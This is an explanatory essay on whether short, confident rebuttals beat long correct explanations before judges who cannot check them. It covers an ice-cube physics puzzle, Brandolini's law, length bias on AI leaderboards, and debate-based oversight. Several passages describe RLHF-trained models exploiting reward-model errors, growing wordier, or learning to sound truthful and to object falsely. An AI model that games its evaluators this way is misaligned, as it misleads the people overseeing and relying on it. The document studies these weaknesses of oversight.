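# Whether short rebuttals beat long correct explanations before human evaluators

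## An answer, an objection and a judge who cannot check

Developers of AI systems rely on people to compare answers and choose the better one, and these choices guide the systems' further training. This works while people can check what they are reading. When they can't, they may have to choose between a long explanation and someone who states, briefly and confidently, that the explanation is wrong. One worry is that the objection has an unfair advantage, because answering a one-sentence objection takes a page and the reader may give up before finishing it. False objections would then beat true explanations, and an AI system trained on those choices would learn to object. There are also reasons to expect the opposite, so we need evidence to determine whether short rebuttals win.

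### The ice cube with a bubble in it

An ice cube with a large air bubble floats in a glass of water. When the cube melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? A version of this puzzle appears in L. C. Epstein's book *Thinking Physics*. In *Writeup*, their account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give the puzzle as an example of the questions they used with human judges. They liked such problems because they require careful thinking about concepts but very little mathematics.

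The level stays the same. Take a cube with 92 grams of ice around a bubble of 20 cubic centimetres. A full solution runs to twelve steps:

1. The ice weighs 92 grams, and the air in the bubble is as dense as the air in the room.
2. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water.
3. A gram of water fills one cubic centimetre.
4. Suppose the bubble moves up through the ice until it sits above the waterline.
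5. Nothing has become heavier or lighter, so the cube pushes aside as much water as before.
6. The bubble is now air with air around it, and the room air lifts it by exactly what it weighs, so it adds no load.
7. Pierce the thin ice above the bubble: the air inside joins the air outside, and the water level does not move.
8. What floats now is 92 grams of plain ice with a hollow in it.
9. By steps 2 and 3, it pushes aside 92 cubic centimetres of water.
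10. Melting changes the volume of the ice but not its weight, so it leaves 92 grams of water.
11. By step 3, that water fills 92 cubic centimetres.
12. The meltwater therefore fills exactly the space that the ice took up below the surface, and the level stays where it was.

Epstein's own answer uses the same trick of moving the bubble to the top and popping it, according to neorich, a Physics Forums user. The rest is the standard account of floating ice. The University of Illinois' *Floating Ice* (2007) gives that account in a few sentences, and a Purdue University exercise derives it with algebra.

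Neorich could follow Epstein's argument and still did not accept it. Air has mass, neorich reasoned, so the bubble helps to hold the cube down, and once the air has floated off the level must drop. Boiled down to one sentence, the objection is:

> The solution is wrong, because the trapped air has weight and that weight leaves the glass when the air escapes, so the level must fall.

This is false. The air in the bubble weighs about 24 milligrams, as much as half a drop of water, but the room air lifts it by the same amount and the two cancel. (Strictly, the room air also lifts the ice itself a little, which the textbook answer neglects. Counting it, the level rises by about a fifth of a drop, bubble or no bubble.)

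Both texts then go to a judge, the person or, in some experiments, the AI model that decides which side is right. This judge knows no physics and has ten minutes, the limit that Barnes and colleagues set. The objection starts from two true claims, that air has weight and that it escapes. To reject the objection, the judge has to notice that step 6 already deals with it and then believe step 6, which rests on the unfamiliar idea that air holds things up much as water does. The solution is about seven times as long as the objection, and one bad step would invalidate it.

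### Four properties of a short rebuttal

The sentence about the trapped air differs from the twelve-step solution in length, expressed confidence ("is wrong", "must fall"), correctness and role (one is an attack and the other a defense). If the judge sides with the sentence, any of these four differences could be the reason.

A false objection need not be short or confident. An objector could write hesitantly that the solution may have overlooked the weight of the air, or spend a page on the density of gases. A short, confident objection can also be true. In another version of Epstein's puzzle, the ice holds an iron railway spike, and the water level falls when the ice melts. If somebody argued in twelve steps that the spike makes no difference, one sentence would refute them: the spike sinks, and on the bottom it displaces less water than it did while the ice carried it.

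Objections also differ in how much they give the judge to check. A dismissal is a short, confident statement that an argument is wrong, with little or no support, such as "This is wrong, the level falls." A located objection identifies the step it disputes, such as "Step 6 is wrong, because room air cannot lift a bubble through ice." This objection is just as false as the dismissal, but a judge with ten minutes can spend all of them checking step 6. The sentence about the trapped air falls between the two, since it gives a reason but doesn't identify a step.

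Each pairing below would isolate something different.

| First text | Second text | What the judge's choice can show |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct solution | Short, confident, false objection | Whether the false objection wins: the direct test |
| Long correct solution | The same false objection at length | Against the first row, what brevity contributes |
| Long correct solution | The same false objection, short but hesitant | Against the first row, what confidence contributes |
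| Long correct solution | Short, confident wrong answer that attacks nothing | Against the first row, what attacking contributes |
| Long wrong solution | Short, confident, true objection | Whether judges follow the truth or simply the objector |
| Long correct solution | Short correct solution | Length bias only |

Length bias, in the last row, is a preference for longer (or shorter) text that the quality of the text does not explain. The many studies that vary length in roughly this way do not show whether short rebuttals beat long correct explanations, because in that row neither text is a rebuttal and neither is false. A reader could always prefer long answers and still abandon one once someone claims it contains an error.

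Length is also hard to vary by itself, because longer texts usually contain more. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, made one side of an argument more verbose partly by adding a supporting reason, so a judge who preferred that side might have been responding to the reason rather than to the length. Experiments in which two sides argue before a judge usually hold both sides to the same length. The instructions to debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for instance, include a word limit. This is sensible if the aim is a fair contest, but it removes the difference in length that would need to be tested.

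### How a verdict becomes a training signal

A rater is a judge who scores or compares AI answers to produce data for training or ranking. The best-known use of this data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that raters prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes RLHF in three stages. Developers first train a language model on example answers. They then collect raters' comparisons and train a second model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model, without changing it too much.

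The second model is the reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in November 2026, gives the usual form. The reward model assigns every answer a score. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that raters made. The formula has no term for correctness. Lambert points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

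Suppose a user pastes in the twelve steps and asks whether they are right. One answer explains at length that they are, and the other objects in a sentence. If raters who cannot follow the physics pick at random, d comes out near zero and the reward model learns no preference for either answer. If 60 in 100 pick the objection (an invented figure), d comes out at about 0.4 in the objection's favour. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind averages out random errors, but this error is systematic, so more data only makes the estimate of 0.4 more precise. The error becomes part of the training target, and the last stage of training pushes the language model towards objecting. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) conclude more generally in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true from false, RLHF trains models to sound truthful. Barnes and colleagues compare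 this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and AI models supply much of the feedback that people once gave. But Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. AI judges can also make systematic errors, and a model in training can learn these as well as it learns those of human judges.

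Scalable oversight refers to methods for weaker judges to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In consultancy, one of two recurring arrangements in the research, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Michael and colleagues assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time to represent a worst case of what could happen under RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, because one model answers and one person decides whether to accept the answer.

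*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version of debate in which two opposing AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Many recent forms of debate set a critic, a model or person whose role is to find fault with another's answer, against a solution's author. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reward each side according to its share of an AI judge's votes. The judge votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes go to the author, the author's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. A judge that believes objections too readily therefore increases the critic's reward.

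Some critics must object to an answer, while others are free to agree with it. One of the two prompts that Kenton and colleagues tried tells the critic to make the strongest case against the solution, whatever its merits. The critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may endorse the answer instead. The ice-cube judge would benefit from knowing which kind of critic is objecting, because the mere fact of an objection is some evidence of an error if the critic often agrees, but none if the critic always objects.

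How badly this goes wrong depends on the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier that could extend the reach of a judge who reasons well, but also magnify the biases of one who does not.

### Three views, and a test that could separate them

On the first view, dismissing an explanation takes less effort than giving one, so a false objection can win because answering it takes more time and attention than the judge has. On the second, evaluators mistake length and detail for quality, so the twelve steps have the advantage whether or not they are correct. On the third, falsehood is harder to defend because an honest opponent can always point to the flaw. Irving and colleagues claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

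The views differ first on whether a judge would take a text too long to check as a sign of knowledge or suspect that it contains hidden errors. They also differ on the effect of letting the defender reply. The objection about the trapped air is itself a false claim, so if the third view is right, a second round should weaken it. On the first view, a second round may only give the judge more to read. It also matters whether the objector has to say where the error is, since a dismissal contains very little that anybody could refute.

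An ideal test would use many puzzles with known answers and vary length, confidence, role and correctness independently, giving sixteen combinations. Part of this design could follow Liu and colleagues, who had language models generate debates about detective stories. They applied each rhetorical style sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect, and left the other side's words unchanged. This separates the effect of a style from the advantage of arguing for the truth.

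The test would also have to record what judges believed before they read anything, and reward them for honest probabilities. Michael and colleagues do both. A judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally give to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round they ask for. Before that deduction, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, one who reaches 90% on the right answer scores about −0.15, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.3.

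The experimenter could isolate the effect of the rebuttals by using the "double consultancy" condition from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). In this condition, the judge reads a case for each answer side by side, but neither advocate has seen the other's case. Any difference in results between this condition and a debate comes from the rebuttals.

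The two most important numbers would then be the share of judges who side with a false objection to a correct solution and the share who side with a true objection to a wrong one. If both are high, judges are believing whoever objects, but if only the second is high, they can tell true objections from false ones. The strong form of the claim that short rebuttals beat long correct explanations is that the first share exceeds one half. A weaker and perhaps more plausible form is that the first share rises when the same false objection gets shorter. Even the weaker form would take many verdicts to establish, since telling a share of 50% from one of 60% with the usual statistical safeguards requires nearly 400 on each side of the comparison.

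## The view that dismissing costs less than explaining

Long before anyone built an AI system, people complained that objecting takes less work than answering. George Horne's *Letters on Infidelity*, published anonymously in Oxford in 1784, defends the Bible against sceptics who pointed to difficulties in it. Raising a difficulty takes no research, but settling one can take laborious research into ancient customs, a half-understood language and errors of translation. "Pertness and ignorance may ask a question in three lines", Horne writes in the eighth letter, and a learned person then needs thirty pages to answer it. He adds that somebody asks the same question again the next year, as if nobody had written on the subject.

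Horne also claims in the same passage that people in general "like short objections better than long answers". The first claim is about how much work each side has to do, and this second one is about what audiences prefer. Later versions of the complaint mostly repeat the first, although the second matters more for who wins. Horne gives no evidence for the preference and says only that people have it "for one reason or another".

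The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made the same complaint about opponents of free trade in 1845. In *Economic Sophisms*, he writes that they "need only a few words to set forth a half-truth", while showing that it is only half true takes "long and arid dissertations". He explains that a tariff does visible good in one place, while its harm is spread thinly over everybody else. Anyone can point to thirty workmen who lost their jobs to a machine, but an economist has to trace a chain of effects to show the machine's benefits. On this account, the side that the visible effects support has the shorter argument, whether or not it is right.

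The modern version is Brandolini's law, named after the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini, who wrote on Twitter in January 2013 that refuting bullshit takes "an order of magnitude" more energy than producing it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and then watched the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and a journalist attack each other on television. The saying became popular in 2014 after someone tweeted a photo of Brandolini presenting it at a conference, according to *Bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

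*Take the time and effort to correct misinformation* (Williamson, 2016) presented Brandolini's law to readers of *Nature*. Phil Williamson had coordinated British research on ocean acidification, in which about 100 researchers produced about 250 papers. An article in *The Spectator* claimed that this work had added no more than "a few hours' basic research" could. Williamson complained to the magazine, published a rebuttal and then took the complaint to the press regulator. The article's author dismissed the rebuttal, writing that Williamson's work should be squashed like a slug. Williamson says that Brandolini's law "certainly applies in this case", but he still thinks scientists should reply, because they are writing for open-minded readers and don't need to convert the author.

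### The Gish gallop

A related complaint is that some debaters make more false claims than anyone could answer. Eugenie Scott, then director of the National Center for Science Education (NCSE) in the United States, named this the "Gish gallop" after Duane Gish, a creationist who often debated biologists. *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994) describes creationists talking for 45 minutes or an hour and making errors in every paragraph. Scott's later definition, as quoted by NCSE, covers claims that the opponent "has no possibility of refuting in the time available", some of which may be true. If the biologist deals with five errors, the audience thinks "Yeah, but..." and wonders about the sixth.

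The gallop consists of many weak points, and it is long. At 150 words a minute, a fairly ordinary speaking speed, 45 minutes of speech is nearly 7,000 words. A judge who prefers the side that says more would also prefer the galloper, so successful gallops are poor evidence that brevity wins. Gish also talked fast and with confidence, according to Scientific American (2024), and either habit could have helped him.

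Scott also describes the short dismissal. A creationist only has to say "It didn't happen", or that radiometric dating doesn't work, and the biologist has to start teaching basic science. But Scott's account is weak evidence about how a neutral judge would respond, because many people in these audiences came on church buses to cheer for the creationist, and some sponsors advertised only to believers.

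Scott proposed debating one narrow topic at a time, with ten minutes for the opening, five for the rebuttal and two for a final reply. This format limits the number of claims but doesn't stop a debater from making a short, flat denial. Scott expected it to give the biologist at least a fighting chance, and reports that Gish's institute refused to debate whenever anyone proposed it. If Scott was right, the number of claims was a bigger problem than how short each one was.

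### A model of the costs

According to Brandolini's law, producing an adequate answer to a claim takes about ten times as much effort as producing the claim. The law doesn't include the effort that a judge choosing between the two sides spends reading and following the answer.

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which pools 190 studies with 18,573 participants. A judge with ten minutes can therefore read about 2,400 words. Suppose that an objection takes 20 words and an adequate reply takes 200, a ratio chosen to match the adage. The replies to twelve objections would then take up all the judge's time. (If the judge also reads the objections, time runs out during the eleventh exchange.) The objector has written only 240 words, and the judge would have no time to read a reply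 to a thirteenth objection, however good it was.

This explains how a gallop could work, but it is a much weaker explanation of how a single short objection could. One objection and its reply take 55 seconds to read, which leaves the judge with nine minutes. For one objection to use up the judge's time, the reply would have to take far longer to understand than to read. A 200-word reply fills ten minutes only if the judge slows down to 20 words a minute, a twelfth of normal speed. Somebody with no physics might read that slowly while trying to work out why room air holds up a bubble. The strongest version of this view is therefore about difficulty, and length matters mainly because hard explanations tend to be long.

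AI and the reuse of old replies both change the costs, but not all of them:

| Cost | Who pays it | If AI writes the texts | If the defender reuses an old reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the objection, *p* | Objector | Falls sharply | No change |
| Producing the reply, *a* | Defender | Falls sharply | Falls to the cost of finding it |
| Reading and following the reply, *r* | Judge | No change for a reply of the same length and difficulty | No change |

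False claims were already easy to produce, and *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) notes that generative AI has made them easier. It also makes replies easier to produce, at least when the model can find the right answer. In a debate between two AI systems, both sides can write in seconds, so the ratio of *a* to *p* hardly matters. The judge still needs ten times as long to read 200 words as to read 20. Because the objector can add objections with almost no effort, only a limit on their number or length protects the judge's time. The judge could ask another AI system to summarize the replies, but would then have to decide whether to trust the summary.

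Reusing earlier work can make explaining faster, as the French climate blogger Thomas Wagner shows with his own timings in Bon Pote's *Brandolini's law*. When people deny climate change, he replies with a link to someone else's video, which takes three seconds. Correcting a newspaper editor point by point took him ten minutes, but only because he could link to articles that had taken more than 20 hours to write. If defenders used those articles in 1,000 replies, the original work would come to about 72 seconds per reply. Bastiat had a similar plan and offered his book as a "ready-made" analysis for legislators who had no time to work through the economics themselves.

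The defender also had to write Horne's thirty pages only once, and could have pointed to them when the same question came back the next year. But each new reader would still have had to spend 38 minutes reading them, at 300 words a page, compared with about eight seconds for the three-line question.

### Is it really ten times the effort?

Nobody seems to have measured whether refuting bullshit takes an "order of magnitude" more energy than creating it, as Brandolini said. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* describes the law as a general observation rather than an empirical fact. A safer version is that bullshit *often* takes more energy to refute than to create.

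The figures people give are anecdotal. Jeff Yates, a Radio-Canada journalist who covers disinformation, estimated that a pineapple importer's video about COVID-19 took 15 minutes to make and took him three days to fact-check. Assuming eight-hour days, the fact-check took nearly 100 times as long as the video. But the video made many claims, and the three days included interviewing experts and writing an article that people would want to read.

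Research on fact-checking has measured related quantities. According to *Specious Sites* (2023), false stories spread for one to two months on average before a fact-checker wrote about them, but that delay could be long even if each check took an hour. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) timed volunteers as they checked claims, and the times fell into two clusters. Volunteers could settle some claims quickly by common sense, such as one about a shark swimming on a freeway in Houston, but other claims needed detailed investigation. Giving the volunteers a prepared brief shortened the work. The experiment did not measure how long the claims took to invent, so it gives *a* but not *p*. Still, the two clusters are a reason to doubt that a single ratio fits all claims.

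Many refutations also take little effort. *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation* (2020) found roughly as many COVID-19 tweets countering the false claims about 5G mobile networks as spreading them. Among ordinary users' tweets countering misinformation, those without a link to a professional fact-check were several times as common as those with one. Some of these may have been bad refutations, but they can't all have taken ten times as much effort as the original tweets.

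A reader of Gelman's blog called Kaiser argued that the law is false, because mathematicians need very little time to reject obviously wrong proofs of famous problems. Kaiser's other example was Brian Wansink, a food researcher whose decades of work critics debunked with much less effort. Others replied that finding the errors was the easy part, and that getting the public to forget Wansink's conclusions would take much longer. Both can be right, because "refute" can mean showing an expert that an argument fails, which may take a minute, or changing the mind of everyone who believed its conclusion, which could take years.

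Another comment on the post points out a selection effect. Most bullshit convinces nobody, so nobody bothers to refute it. People remember the cases that stuck, which are likely to be unusually hard to refute. Gelman called this a good point. The effect means that even a careful study of famous falsehoods would overstate the average effort needed to refute one.

### Cheap claims and convincing claims

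Even if the law were exactly true, we couldn't use it to predict which side a judge will believe. A judge might distrust a claim because anyone could have made it within seconds.

Evidence from corrections suggests that a true answer can persuade readers once somebody has done the work of writing it and showing it to them. IFLScience's *Factchecking is actually very effective in challenging disinformation* reports an experiment with around 2,000 people in each of several countries. Some saw only false statements, some saw the statements followed by fact-checks, and the rest saw neither. On a five-point scale, the false statements lowered the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.07 points, and the fact-checks raised it by 0.59, about eight times as much. *Trust the crowd* found that notes written by ordinary users of the social network X reduced confidence in false claims about as much as expert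 fact-checks did.

The evidence is less clear for science. Chan and Albarracin's meta-analysis of 75 studies found that correcting scientific misinformation had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute this result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) have published a reply. But even a failed correction does not show that people prefer short claims, since they may have kept their beliefs for other reasons.

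These experiments also start with a false claim, which someone then corrects. In the ice-cube case, the true explanation comes first and the rebuttal is false. Brandolini's law applies here only indirectly, in that the objection about the trapped air is itself a false claim that the defender may have to refute at length.

In *The Art of Controversy*, an 1831 treatise on how to win arguments unfairly, Schopenhauer describes raising an invalid objection that only an expert can see through, in front of an audience with no expertise. In his example, the expert says that when a mountain range formed, its rock was molten at about 480°F and the sea covered it. The objector replies that the sea would have boiled away at 212°F, and the audience laughs. To answer, the expert has to explain that water boils at a higher temperature under pressure, and that steam from part of the sea would have pressed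 down on the rest and kept it liquid. The expert's geology is also wrong, since granite melts only well above 1,000°F, but the objection still fails. Schopenhauer thinks the trick works best if the objection makes the expert look ridiculous, so the effort of explaining is only part of why it works.

Short objections take just as little effort when they are true, since a critic who finds a bad step can often describe it in a sentence, as Kaiser's mathematicians do. Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie relies on this. The ease of objecting therefore helps honest critics as well as dishonest ones, and judges need some way to tell them apart.

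A comment on Gelman's blog similarly argues that if bullshit is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, a refuter who doesn't care either can answer it with just as little effort. "This is wrong, the level falls" and "No, the level stays the same" are both six words long. The defender needs 200 words only if the judge treats the dismissal as a reason for doubt and expects the defender to remove that doubt. A judge who first asked the objector for a reason would shift the effort back to the objector.

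## The view that raters reward length

A judge who gives up on a long explanation may still favor it, assuming that anyone who wrote so much must know the subject. A one-sentence objection then starts at a disadvantage. Most of the evidence for this view comes from people comparing AI answers, which nearly always differ in length.

### Length on AI leaderboards

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a public website where users ask a question, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Arena ranks the AI models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a single strength for all its answers, chosen to best fit the votes. The formula is the same as the reward model's, except that d is now the difference between two AI models' strengths. If voters like long answers, an AI model that writes them gets a higher strength even when its content is no better.

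In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced "style control" to estimate this effect and remove it from the ranking. They add a term for each feature of style to the difference in strengths. The feature for length is

x = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

with length counted in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 tokens is hardly longer than one of 500 (x = 0.02), but an answer of 40 tokens is much longer than one of 20 (x = 0.33). For a 600-token answer against a 200-token answer, x is 400 / 800, or 0.5.

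Li and colleagues then normalise x, so that the coefficient describes an answer that is longer by one standard deviation, a measure of how much x typically varies between votes. The version of *Does style matter?* on the website of LMSYS, Arena's original research group, gives this coefficient as 0.249. That much extra length multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. If the two models are equally strong, the longer answer wins about 56% of the time.

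The advantage of 600 tokens over 200 depends on the standard deviation. If it were 0.3 (an assumed figure), the longer answer would be 1.67 standard deviations longer and would win about 60% of the time. If it were 0.5, the longer answer would win 56% of the time. The formula limits how much length can help, because x can never exceed 1. With the assumed 0.3, even an extremely long answer would beat an equally good one-word answer only about 70% of the time.

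Length was the dominant style factor. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were all 0.031 or less. When style was controlled for, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th in the ranking and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

These figures don't prove that voters are biased. Li and colleagues point out that their analysis is observational, and that something else may make an answer both longer and better. Their example is a model working through the steps of a reasoning question. Such an answer may win because it is right, and style control would then wrongly attribute part of its advantage to style.

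### What newer votes add

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on comparisons that users make during ordinary conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20% of the time. Two thousand tokens is about 1,500 words, several times the length of the whole ice-cube solution. The win rates are also raw, so they may partly reflect better models happening to write longer answers.

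Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of deeper thought, even though it isn't evidence that an answer is true. If they do, they might interpret a long answer the same way. But slower models could also be better in ways the analysis didn't capture.

Newer data from France show a smaller effect. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a government-run leaderboard. They included only the text that users could see when they voted, and estimated the effects of length, formatting and language together. One extra standard deviation of length went with 8.3% higher odds of winning, which turns an even contest into a 52% chance. The figure was 11.0% for bold text and 16.8% for a varied vocabulary. (The 8.3% isn't directly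 comparable with the 28% from Arena, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the raw difference in tokens, not the proportional one.)

Because the features overlap, it is uncertain how much of the effect is due to length. Length had the largest coefficient when the researchers added it to formatting alone, but the coefficient shrank once they added measures of language, some of which change automatically as a text gets longer. Adding length to a model that already included formatting raised the share of votes it classified correctly only from 63.5% to 63.7%. Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjustment made them a better measure of capability, although removing the effect of length should have helped if it were pure bias.

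The effect also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects when models answered using web search, so in August 2025 Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default again for its web search leaderboard.

In July 2026, Arena started to measure accuracy directly. An automated system extracted more than 2 million claims from answers and searched the web to estimate whether each was true. The models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate. Arena suggests this may be because a long answer with many facts can seem comprehensive and win the vote while also introducing errors, but it did not test this explanation by varying length.

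The same data give readers a reason to be wary of long answers. Outside web search, answers contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would be free of errors, but only a quarter of answers with ten claims would be. Errors probably cluster in some answers, so the real figures should be higher. Still, a reader who can't check the claims should expect more mistakes in a longer answer, yet voters tend to choose the longer one.

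### Padding that adds nothing

Lengthening a text without improving it can show whether people reward length or completeness. Goldberg and colleagues tried this at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and describe the experiment in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023). They added unnecessary explanatory text to ten reviews of submitted papers, increasing the average length from 268 to 755 words. They randomly assigned 458 evaluators to see either an original review or its padded version. All of the evaluators had reviewed papers for the conference or overseen reviewers.

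Goldberg and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators either original reviews or versions padded with nothing useful, and the evaluators gave the padded reviews higher scores. The padded reviews were 2.8 times as long as the originals, close to the ratio of 600 tokens to 200. This experiment is much stronger evidence of length bias than any leaderboard, and it shows that people who know something about the subject can also have the bias.

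This experiment is also closer to the ice-cube case than the leaderboards are, because a peer review is a critic's text. Lengthening the review raised its scores. But those scores measured the review's quality, and a person can find a review thorough without agreeing with its verdict on the paper. Each evaluator also saw only one version, so nobody had to choose between a short text and a long one.

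AI judges show a similar bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave them 50 pairs in which the longer answer was mostly filler, and 25 in which the shorter answer was the longer one cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that rated only quality would choose the complete answer over the cut one, but would have no reason to choose the filler. Three of the judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the cut pairs, which suggests they could recognise completeness, but they also leaned towards the filler.

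In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for AI judges' preference for longer answers. They divide an answer's appeal into "desirability", which includes correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information the answer contains. Their experiments indicate that length affects AI judges through information mass. If so, a judge may choose a longer answer because it contains more information, even if the extra information doesn't help the judge decide whether the answer is right.

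### How training turns a slight preference into much longer answers

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that in a widely used set of human preference data from Anthropic, the chosen answers are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Yet models trained with RLHF became known for writing at great length. A slight preference can have this effect because training pushes models toward answers that score highly, rather than merely copying the raters' choices.

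Suppose a model can give either of two equally good answers, one short and one long, and starts by giving each half the time.

1. Raters compare the two answers and choose the long one 56 times in 100.
2. Trained on these choices, the reward model gives the long answer a score about 0.24 higher.
3. The last stage of RLHF raises the model's average score, but charges a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the solution: the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β).
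4. If β is 0.1, the long answer's advantage becomes e^(0.24/0.1), or odds of 11 to 1. The model now gives the long answer 92% of the time, although raters preferred it only 56% of the time.

A real model can also write answers longer than either of these. Suppose that its lengths start out normally distributed, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 80, and that the score rises by 0.24 for every 80 tokens. The same formula then shifts the mean by 0.24 / 0.1, or 2.4 standard deviations. That is 192 tokens, so the average answer nearly doubles in length. Fewer than one in a hundred of the original answers were that long, so the reward model would be extrapolating from very few examples. (Training usually stops before it reaches this solution, and real rewards don't rise in a straight line forever.)

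This also explains why a correlation that looks harmless in a fixed set of answers may matter in training. *PIKA* (2025) examined a reward model's choices among five answers to each of 5,000 questions. The chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest of the five won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the dominant factor. That is a reasonable reading of those 25,000 answers, but a model in training can write new ones.

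Early RLHF research fits this account. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues found that much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the starting models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues combined several reward models so that their errors might cancel out. This reduced the exploitation of errors but didn't eliminate it, because the reward models shared some errors.

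Formatting can have similar effects. *From Lists to Emojis* found biases towards lists, bold text, links and emojis, and showed that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to create a significant bias in the resulting model. However, the effect of formatting is hard to separate from that of length. On Arena, the coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the analysis included length. In the French data, the effect of lists was too small to distinguish from zero once the researchers controlled for everything else, but the effect of bold text remained. The twelve-step ice-cube solution might gain a little from its numbering, which a one-sentence objection can't have.

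Developers responded by correcting their tests as well as their training. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Its length-controlled version fits a regression to the judge's choices, with a separate term for the difference in length, and then calculates the win rate without that term. This made the test harder to manipulate with wordy answers and brought its rankings closer to those of Arena, where humans vote, according to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026). Since Arena's voters favour length too, the improvement suggests that the AI judge had favoured it even more.

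### Reward models that mark down long correct answers

By 2026, some of these corrections appear to have gone too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They had a small language model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then asked the same language model to rewrite each correct solution "in a much more verbose way" while keeping the answer, which raised the average to 477 words.

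Each reward model scored all three texts. The table shows how often the correct solution scored higher than the incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

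The older model shows length bias. It couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, but it usually scored the correct solution higher when that solution was longer. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

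This is one of the few results in which length hurts a correct explanation. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the share of pairs won by the incorrect solution rose from 19% to 44% when the correct one became verbose, but the verbose correct solution still won more often than not. The incorrect solutions were ordinary attempts of about 184 words, and none attacked the correct solution.

The design leaves some doubt about whether the reward models were responding to length itself. Asking for a rewrite two or three times as long produces repetition and may also introduce mistakes, especially when a small model does the writing, and a muddled solution should get a lower score. Fein and colleagues also never lengthened the incorrect solutions, so the experiment can't show whether the newer models would penalise a long wrong answer just as much.

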